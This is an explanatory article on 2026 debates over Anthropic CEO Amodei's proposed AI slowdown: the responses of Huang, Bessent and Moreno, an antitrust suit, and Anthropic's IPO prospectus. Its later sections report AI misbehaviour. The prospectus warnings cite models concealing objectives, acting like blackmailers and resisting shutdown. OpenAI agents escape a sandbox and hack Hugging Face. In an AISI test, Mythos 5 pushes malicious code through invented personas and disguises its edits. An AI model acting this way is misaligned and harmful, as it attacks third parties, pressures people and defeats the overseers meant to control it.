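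Each man has a point, and much depends on how soon AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects. If that happens within a year or two, Chinese chipmakers will not have time to replace the chips Nvidia withholds, and even a short lead could matter a great deal. If progress is slower, or AI is a more ordinary technology, American companies will have lost a large market because of the controls, and China will have gained a reason to build an industry that no longer needs American chips. Huang cannot treat Amodei's warnings as just a matter of style, partly because his case for selling to China weakens as Washington takes them more seriously.

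### Who stood to gain?

Nvidia would probably lose money if Amodei got his way. Companies buy its chips in huge numbers partly because they expect each generation of models to need more computing power than the last. If investors expected slower progress, they might pay for fewer data centres, and customers might postpone their orders. Some demand would remain, because people would go on using existing models and safety research also needs computing power. A stricter ban on sales to China would hurt Nvidia more directly.

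However, Nvidia also had a stake in Anthropic's success, as both an investor and a supplier. In November 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company, alongside up to $5 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and planned to use Nvidia systems drawing up to one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

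The investment may have become very valuable. Press reports at the time valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, and by September 2026 its leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. If Nvidia bought in at around the earlier valuation, a successful IPO at $2 trillion would multiply the value of its shares several times, even allowing for the shares Anthropic had issued since. Huang had good commercial reasons to want Amodei to sound less alarming, but none to want Anthropic to fail. A private word suited both interests better than a public attack, although he had criticized Amodei openly in Paris before Nvidia invested.

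Anthropic depended on Nvidia less than most of its rivals did because it also trained its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon. This made it easier for Amodei to risk annoying Nvidia, one of Anthropic's main suppliers.

It is just as easy to question Anthropic's motives. Compulsory tests would cost a small competitor a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic, although Amodei's proposed threshold would exempt developers of smaller models. Export controls would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, and might leave more chips for American buyers when supplies were short. Warnings can also work as advertising. A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, Huang told a Goldman Sachs audience that creating a problem was an excellent way to create demand, as Scribner reported. He was describing how alarm over AI and cybersecurity could bring the security industry more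 business. The investor Michael Burry made a similar charge against the AI companies themselves, calling their support for a slowdown "self-serving" and the warnings hype ahead of their IPOs.

That theory fits the cybersecurity warnings better than the others. A bank that hears AI can find flaws in its software has a reason to buy a model that will find them first. It is harder to see why anyone would buy from Anthropic after hearing that its own researchers fear they cannot control what they are building. Such warnings may still impress investors by implying that the technology is immensely powerful, but they also invite the regulation and political hostility that the company listed as risks in its prospectus.

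Commercial interest does not predict very well which side each leader took. Meta and xAI both trailed Anthropic in September 2026 and might have lost from a slowdown, yet Zuckerberg opposed it and Musk endorsed it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", although Google sells computing capacity and designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. The leaders evidently also disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Stan, citing Politico, reports that Huang and Zuckerberg had largely dismissed people who said AI could pose an existential risk, and Huang had been doing so in public long before Amodei proposed a slowdown.

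## What did Bessent mean by "alarmism without solutions"?

Four days after the White House lunch, Axios published Scott Bessent's objection to people who warned of an AI catastrophe and then expected Washington to deal with it. Bessent accepted that the government should prepare for a catastrophe, whereas Huang had called such predictions unscientific.

### The exchange on "The Axios Show"

Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed Bessent at the Treasury. They discussed AI and other subjects, including the effect of the Iran war on the cost of living (Axios, 2026).

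Allen asked whether the doomsday fears about AI were "BS". Bessent replied that "we have to be prepared for every occasion", but added, "this alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership." Allen objected that the warnings came from chief executives, who were "basically screaming for regulation" and saying they might lose control of AI. Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down," and compared them to Hannibal Lecter, the serial killer in *The Silence of the Lambs*, pleading "stop me before I kill again". *Scott Bessent Compares AI Execs To Hannibal Lecter* (James, 2026) quotes the exchange.

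Outlets disagree about which question drew the advice to slow down. Axios' own report, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), presents it as a reply about losing control of AI. Stan and a Chinese report, *贝森特批评AI风险警告是危言耸听* (新浪财经, 2026), present it as a reply about calls for regulation. Allen had raised both in one sentence, and each outlet reported half of it. The reply fits either half, because a company that fears losing control can slow down without a law.

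Bessent did not name Amodei in any of these remarks. But Amodei was one of the chief executives Allen had in mind, and Bessent made no exception for him.

His other comments on AI were milder. "We want safe acceleration," he told Allen. He said that people at the labs had to accept responsibility, and that he thought the labs now agreed. According to 财联社's *贝森特驳斥“AI末日论* (2026), a Chinese wire report, his example was OpenAI, which had shelved the release of a new model after internal tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions. In that case, a company did hold back a model without a law requiring it. But on the day the interview appeared, David Robinson, a safety leader at OpenAI, publicly resigned because he thought the company was moving too fast to be sure its models would not seriously damage society.

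Bessent also said the government's reviews of new models were voluntary, but the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. Brown's report names no legal power that would allow this. Amodei wanted Congress to grant such a power and limit the grounds for using it. Both men agreed that the government might have to stop a model, but under Bessent's version a company cannot know in advance what would trigger an intervention, and officials have more room to favor some companies.

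Bessent thought the country was focusing too much on the "hard scramble to the frontier" and told Allen, "We really need to start worrying more about resilience and defense, too." He had been worried about this for months. In June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money. Stronger defences would help whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent that had escaped its makers' control.

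### The refusal of a "liability shield"

The advice to slow down was a short version of an argument Bessent had made on CNBC on 21 September. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes it at length. Bessent asked viewers to imagine AI companies, or a current employee, announcing a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event", and the companies then telling the government, "Take the liability off of our hands." He said the administration would not do that. He called such a deal "good business for them, bad business for the American people" and said the companies "can slow down any time they want to".

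Bessent was describing what economists call moral hazard, in which people take bigger risks when somebody else will pay for the losses. Banks, for example, can lend recklessly when they expect a government rescue. Bessent applied the same reasoning to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He called it the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", which ruled out blaming the AI.

His reasoning about incentives is sound, but he misdescribed what Amodei had asked for. None of the three steps in Amodei's plan would protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Amodei did want the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That waiver would let rivals discuss safety without breaking competition law, but the victims of an AI-driven cyberattack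 could still sue.

A stronger version of Bessent's worry is that government approval can protect companies from lawsuits even if nobody asks for that protection. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A company whose model had passed a compulsory federal test might try the same defence. But Congress could prevent this by writing into the law that passing the test does not limit anyone's right to sue. The risk is therefore a weak reason to oppose a testing law, though it is a reason to draft one carefully.

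### A warning system with China

On 20 September, the day before the CNBC interview, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. At the meeting, Bessent suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Beijing did not say whether it accepted the idea, and the two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date.

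Two weeks later Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose such a system and thought Beijing would agree. He had probably raised the idea in September without making a formal offer.

According to Brown, the September talks covered agents that nobody controls, as well as cyber and biological threats from non-state groups with AI. Amodei's essay warned of the same dangers. Bessent was especially worried about Chinese open-source models, which he described as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but "without guardrails". He believed the Chinese had not realised how powerful these models were until incidents such as one in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

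Bessent never repeated Trump's word "hoax" in the remarks that these outlets quoted, and his diplomacy would make little sense if he thought the danger was imaginary. The government is also planning for emergency calls about AI, which it would have little reason to do if it saw no real danger.

The plan is harder to reconcile with what Trump told reporters in late September, that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. Whether the two conflict depends on what he meant by a deal. A notification system would not limit what either country builds, so Trump could accept one and still refuse such limits. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, before they first limited their arsenals in 1972. But the 1971 arrangement was a signed safety agreement. If Trump was ruling out any such agreement,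 Bessent was working on something the president did not want.

The system would also depend on American companies reporting incidents to their own government, since Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. Amodei's June proposal to require companies to report safety incidents promptly would help.

Amodei's plan and Bessent's diplomacy also both involved talking to China about safety. Four days after the September essay appeared, Bessent said the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The article also reported that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry had rejected them too, and warned that week against "fear-mongering".

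### Had Amodei offered no solutions?

If Bessent's charge was aimed at Amodei, it was wrong. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for compulsory testing, and the September essay added further measures. Bessent must have known about at least some of these proposals, because his "liability shield" argument responded to what AI companies had asked for in the week after the essay.

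Bessent would have been more accurate if he had said that Amodei offered solutions the administration rejected. Trump had ruled out new federal rules and a slowdown, arguing that they would help China catch up. That objection may be right, but its supporters have to argue it for each proposal. For a compulsory test before release, for example, they would have to show how much it would delay American companies and whether China could use the delay. Saying "without solutions" implies that there are no proposals to discuss, which leaves that argument unmade.

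The administration had not rejected all of Amodei's proposals. The Accord that Trump had just praised calls for external evaluators, though with less access than Amodei wanted. Bessent was pursuing cooperation with China and claimed a right to intervene against unsafe models.

The charge is stronger if a "solution" means a reliable way to control AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan for that. Amodei's measures would give researchers more time and make problems easier to notice, but would not by themselves make a model safe. The same is true of Bessent's advice to slow down.

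Dave Karpf, who had already objected to letting the industry police itself, criticised the proposals from the opposite direction. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that they all had "the vague shape of a good idea" but failed in the details. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator such as METR has no such backing. This is a weakness in the part of the plan that Anthropic could carry out alone. Amodei's answer was to ask governments to make the arrangement compulsory, which the administration did not want.

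Bessent may have been thinking of other people when he spoke of "some of the AI community". Hubinger had given a frightening number without proposing a policy, although he was a researcher replying to a colleague, not campaigning for a law. Bill Gates had warned that AI could cause a billion deaths, but he too had called for regulation. Bessent returned to the subject in November, in remarks covered by WORLD's *Bessent blames tech company messaging for AI backlash* (2026).

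### Could a worried company slow down by itself?

Bessent's other point, that Anthropic sets its own pace, is harder for Amodei to answer. A law might take years, while Amodei could delay the next model tomorrow, and a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead and stay ahead. The joke about Hannibal Lecter suggests that only a lack of self-control prevents such a delay. Amodei instead blames competition, which he says can produce a "race to the bottom".

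An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Companies A and B each make a profit of $50 billion a year. Each can either race or slow down. If one races while the other slows down, it takes $30 billion of the other's profit. But each company that races also costs both companies an average of $20 billion a year, because it risks an accident that would scare off customers and bring restrictions on the whole industry. The table gives the yearly profits in billions of dollars.

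| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B slows down, A makes 60 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A makes 10 by racing and nothing by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and make 10 each, although each would have made 50 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out harm to the public, which would make the outcome worse without changing either company's choice.

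Companies race in this example because they can win $30 billion, more than the $20 billion their own racing costs them. If customers reward safety, as Huang believes, racing wins less. If it won only $15 billion from a cautious rival, each company would do better to slow down, and no government would need to step in.

Liability could have the same effect, so Bessent's refusal to lift it is more useful than his joke. Suppose racing carries a one-in-ten chance each year of a disaster for which a court would order the company to pay $150 billion. That adds an average cost of $15 billion a year, enough to make slowing down the better choice. But if the company could pay only $80 billion before going bankrupt, the average cost would be only $8 billion a year, and the company would race. Liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that worried Amodei most. He feared that a swarm of agents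 could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody can sue after an extinction.

A law that made both companies slow down would also solve the problem, and an agreement between them might too, if each could see what the other was doing. A company that secretly broke the agreement would gain $10 billion in the first year. Once its rival found out and started racing too, the company that cheated would make $10 billion a year instead of $50 billion. Few companies would break the agreement if they expected to be caught quickly, which is why Amodei's plan starts with inspectors.

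Bessent might reply that executives who believed their own warnings would slow down anyway. In the example, he would be right if each racing company cost both of them $40 billion instead of $20 billion, because slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. But this assumes that a company removes its share of the danger by slowing down. If the danger depends only on the fastest company's speed, A faces the same danger when B races alone, and also loses its customers. A would then slow down if it trusted B to do the same, and race if it didn't. An executive who sees the industry this way can sincerely fear the technology, keep building it and ask for a binding agreement. That makes Amodei's position coherent, but it doesn't show that he has judged the industry correctly.

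There is some evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They had an interest in saying so, since it excuses their part in the race. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model also shows that a company can hold back despite the pressure.

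Bessent's advice also conflicts with his own aims if he meant it for the whole industry. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him saying in the same interview that "We cannot lose our lead" to China, because the United States would lose leverage in negotiations. That lead would shrink if every American company slowed down. He more likely meant that a company with doubts about a particular model should hold it back, which was also Huang's advice. This is sensible, but the company with the fewest doubts would then set the overall pace of development.

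### The lawsuit over the slowdown

AI companies that agree to slow down together take a legal risk that a company slowing down on its own does not. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in a federal court in northern California. They claimed that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. They also wanted to represent other subscribers nationwide.

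They argued that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals. Huamani reports that the complaint also cites the July statement as a sign that the companies had begun coordinating earlier.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs accepted that any company could slow down by itself, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. They opposed an agreement between rivals that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Bessent would probably oppose such an agreement too, but the administration had also rejected the regulation that the plaintiffs were willing to accept.

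The suit faces an early difficulty because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must present facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Musk had promised nothing, and Altman had promised only to let inspectors in, not to delay a product.

If the plaintiffs could prove an agreement to slow down, good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected that defence and held that Congress should decide whether competition was bad for safety. Amodei therefore had a practical reason to ask for a waiver. Altman thought the companies could start work without one.

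As of September, no judge in the case had ruled on whether the companies had agreed to anything, or on whether the four subscribers could represent the rest. The companies had not responded to requests for comment. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Both the plaintiffs and Bessent said a worried company should pause.

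A Justice Department promise not to prosecute would only partly protect the companies, since private plaintiffs could still sue. Amodei would probably need Congress to grant a reliable waiver.

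## What did Moreno's letter object to?

Bernie Moreno, like Huang, disliked the way Amodei talked about AI, but he tied his complaint to Anthropic's share sale in a public letter on 5 October. He did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He thought trading in the shares could begin that month.

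Moreno wanted Amodei to change his message rather than his product. According to 李, Moreno urged him to say more about how superintelligence could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and counter the threats AI creates.

### The statements Moreno quoted

Moreno accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary", citing four statements. He wrote that they showed that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse", as Stan reports.

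| Statement | Who made it | Is it Amodei's view? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | No. Coxon was accusing Anthropic as well as OpenAI |
| The chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is more than 10% | Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher | Not necessarily. Hubinger gave it as his own estimate |
| Amodei agrees with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him" | Amodei, to CNN | Yes, but it doesn't commit him to any particular claim of Coxon's |
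| There is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Amodei, at a conference in 2025 | Yes, but "badly" can mean much less than extinction |

Moreno quoted these people accurately, except that he wrote "SI" where Amodei had spoken of AI. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported Coxon's phrase the day after the resignation, and Hubinger did give that figure.

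The quotations are weak evidence about Amodei, however. Coxon's accusation against Anthropic cannot show what Amodei's own instincts are. Hubinger's statement is more relevant, because a chief executive has some responsibility for what senior staff say in public, and Moreno could fairly have asked whether Amodei shared the estimate. But Moreno's argument about investors depends on predictions of extinction, and only one of the four statements, Hubinger's, explicitly predicts it.

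Moreno could have found better evidence in Anthropic's draft prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), published on 29 September, six days before his letter, reported that Anthropic planned to tell these investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

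### What he wanted Amodei to talk about instead

Moreno also complained that Amodei did not tell Americans in his commentary how the technology could defend them against the dangers he described. That is true of the four statements, but Amodei had written a great deal about AI's benefits. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI could do for biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace. Amodei later said he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

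Most people will never read those essays, though, and a remark about a 25% chance of disaster spreads much faster than an argument about neuroscience. Moreno's advice makes more sense as a point about what the public hears.

Amodei had already responded to similar criticism in August, when people blamed his warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power for a backlash against AI. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he admitted AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He thought the best answer to critics was "actually curing cancer" and other diseases. He also endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

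The two men disagreed less about American leadership than the letter suggests. Moreno wrote that the country could address the risks of frontier AI without pausing development or giving up its technological lead. Amodei had asked for neither. He wanted to slow development without halting it, and his proposal depended on the United States keeping its lead.

### Do the warning and the invitation contradict each other?

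A company can say without contradiction that its shares are a good investment and that its product might kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone with $1,000 to invest believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and make everything she owns worthless. If people survive, she expects Anthropic shares to be worth $1,500 and a government bond to be worth $1,100. On average, she would have $1,350 from the shares (90% of $1,500) or $990 from the bond (90% of $1,100). The shares are the better investment, and they still would be if the chance of extinction were 50%, because the risk reduces the average value of both by the same proportion.

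A smaller disaster affects the choice much more. If there were no risk of extinction but a 40% chance that an escaped AI agent would do enough damage to bankrupt Anthropic, the shares would be worth $900 on average and the bond would still be worth $1,100. An investor who cares only about money should worry more about lawsuits, new regulations and limited accidents than about extinction.

In the example, buying shares does not change the danger. That is a reasonable assumption for one person with $1,000, but investors as a group fund the building of more powerful models. Anyone who thinks Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely has a moral reason not to invest, however good the returns. Moreno touched on this when he described the money as funding Anthropic's "continued development".

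Moreno's argument works better as a challenge to Amodei's sincerity. He can ask why Amodei is building the product if he believes the warnings, and why he is frightening people if he doesn't. Amodei can reply that the danger is real but avoidable, and that Anthropic's involvement reduces it. That reply depends on the case for building AI at all.

### What the law requires Anthropic to disclose

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them. The company does this in a prospectus, part of a filing called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. If the filing leaves out an important fact that it should have included, investors who lose money can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Fortune (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic and OpenAI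 would both have to disclose their risks, "including perhaps existential ones".

The law covers risks to the investment, and it is debatable whether human extinction is one that an investor can usefully consider. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no other company in modern history had included such extreme warnings. But Anthropic would have been unwise to leave them out. Its chief executive and one of its leading safety researchers had discussed catastrophe in public, and after a serious accident, investors' lawyers would have asked why the prospectus did not mention the risk. Detailed warnings also protect the company, because investors who knew about a risk will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled them.

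The disclosure rules explain only some of what Moreno objected to. No law required Amodei to give a conference a numerical estimate of the risk of disaster, or to tell CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

However, following Moreno's advice also carried a legal risk. A company generally may not offer shares to the public before it has publicly filed its S-1, and the SEC can treat promotional publicity as an offer. Anthropic had submitted only a confidential draft when Moreno wrote. Anthropic (2026) gave almost no details when it announced that draft on 1 June, and stated that the announcement was "not an offer to sell securities". Amodei could keep discussing the benefits of AI in general, but a new campaign promoting Anthropic's technology just before the sale might have attracted the SEC's attention.

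### What the prospectus contains

Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, three weeks after Moreno's letter. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic's prospectus still contained the sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added that some of its staff shared the concern.

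Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to keep control of its models:

- Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result".
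- AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and have tried to resist being shut down.

Mills also describes one of the incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models in these incidents were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight, which makes a hidden plan less likely.

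In another passage, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. This bears on Bessent's argument that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. If the company couldn't pay all the damages, its shareholders could lose their whole investment but would not normally have to pay the rest.

The prospectus also describes the government as a source of risk. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if the company won. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A serious accident at another AI company could also lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic. Nolan's list of political risks includes the possibility that the government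 would nationalise the company. She also counts Amodei's reputation among the threats that Anthropic described, so investors had reason to worry about a senator's public attack on him.

### Why build something that might kill people?

Anthropic's founders answered this question in a letter to future shareholders. They wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and said they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

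Since long before the prospectus, Anthropic has argued that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not it takes part, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. They can study the most advanced models, set an example for competitors and speak to governments with more authority. Staying among the leaders costs an enormous amount of money, and selling shares is a way to raise it.

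Much depends on whether other companies would build the same technology just as quickly without Anthropic. Each strong competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. If Anthropic has made the race faster, that harm counts against whatever good its safety research and example have done. By September, Amodei no longer thought that setting an example was enough.

The sale could make it harder for Anthropic to exercise restraint. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Mills sees a growing conflict between safety and the demands of stock market investors. Anthropic has some protection because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the company's public purpose and the interests of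 people it affects. The directors may therefore delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but this legal form includes no rule for when they should.

Moreno's question is a good one, but it doesn't support his conclusion. If a product might kill the people paying for its development, its maker should make it safer or stop developing it, since talking about it less wouldn't reduce the danger.

### How expensive were the shares?

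Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, or about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That implies revenue of roughly $48 billion a year. He was probably using the $47 billion "run-rate" that Anthropic reported in May. A run-rate scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year, so it is not what the company earned over the previous twelve months. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) had made the same calculation in September and got 42.6.

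Later results support the estimate. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, according to Semafor, which is an annual rate of more than $46 billion. That quarter ended in June, and the company was growing very quickly, so its revenue was probably higher by October. That would make the multiple lower than Moreno's.

A price of 42 times revenue is still extremely high. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would need 42 years to take in its $2 trillion price, even before paying for staff and computers. Investors accept such a price only if they expect enormous growth. Anthropic was aiming for up to $200 billion in annual revenue by 2028, which would make $2 trillion 10 times revenue. The belief that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful supports both the price and Amodei's warnings, so investors who dismiss his fears as fantasy also have reason to ask whether they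 are paying too much.

The sale price was somewhat lower than Moreno expected. Anthropic set it at $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It had planned to charge $70 to $78, but demand was strong. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, and that the shares opened at $111.50 and briefly took its value above $2 trillion.

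The shares fell about 13% from their opening price by the end of the day. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a closing price of just over $97, which values the company at about $1.75 trillion. People who had bought at the offer price were still up 17%.

Moreno was right that the sale would involve ordinary savers. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. The full 20% would be about $16 billion of the money raised. The warnings evidently did not put off enough buyers to spoil the sale, although nobody can tell from the price whether investors weighed or ignored them.

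### Warren's questions

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, saw the same kind of warning as a reason to question the company more closely. She wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after the prospectus came out, and said she was deeply concerned about the risks in it. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how the money from the share sale would affect the risks. She wanted answers by 3 November, before the shares went on sale.

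Warren also asked about Anthropic's finances, including spending commitments it could not cancel. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, about nine times what the sale raised and 16 years of revenue at the rate reported in May. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if customers use Claude less than Anthropic expects. Slower growth could therefore cause shareholders heavy losses even if no AI system misbehaves.

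Warren also asked how much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company. The answer would be more useful to ordinary investors than another estimate of the chance of extinction. When companies pay each other, sales can look healthier than demand from independent customers would justify. Microsoft, for example, invests in Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and is one of its large customers.

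Warren's suspicion of large share sales extended beyond Anthropic and AI safety. In June she had urged the SEC to delay SpaceX's IPO because of the company's valuation and governance and the risk to people's retirement savings, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026).

Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on the same day as Warren, requesting a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or bypassed safeguards. They also asked the companies to report any new incident within 48 hours, or within 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. Moreno, by contrast, had asked Amodei to say less about what could go wrong.

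Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Moreno or Warren, and there is no sign that Warren's letter delayed the sale. Amodei sounded more hopeful when he addressed investors in November. In a video quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully.

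## Does the evidence support the warnings?

Whether the charge of alarmism is fair depends on how great the danger is. Bessent and Moreno said little about that, and Huang said only that predictions of the end of the world were unscientific. Amodei had warned of several dangers, and he could be right about cyberattacks but wrong about jobs. By December 2026 there was good evidence that rogue AI agents were a serious danger, but little sign of the mass unemployment he had forecast. Nobody could test the estimates of the chance of extinction.

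### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident Amodei cited in his essay began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well some of its most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computer environment from which the models could reach the internet only to install certain software. The models used a lot of computing power to seek full internet access, and got it through a previously unknown flaw. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them with the test, and broke in.

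Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the intrusion lasted until 13 July and involved tens of thousands of automated actions. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was. OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion for days, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

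Two other summaries on the same monitor seem to disagree about the damage. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions stolen data and break-ins at four more platforms, while *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says the agents took no customer data. Both can be true if the agents took only material related to the test.

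Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called the attack "almost entirely self-directed". He compared the test to locking a student in a room with instructions to behave as badly as possible, leaving for the weekend, and returning to find that the student had got out. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, so their hacking is no surprise, but they chose a real victim and OpenAI did not stop them. This was a loss of control, though it was brief and did little harm.

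### The British test in July

Two weeks later, something similar happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions between 25 and 28 July that went beyond the challenge and affected the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the challenge | Number of such actions |
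|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human alertness had prevented a worse result.

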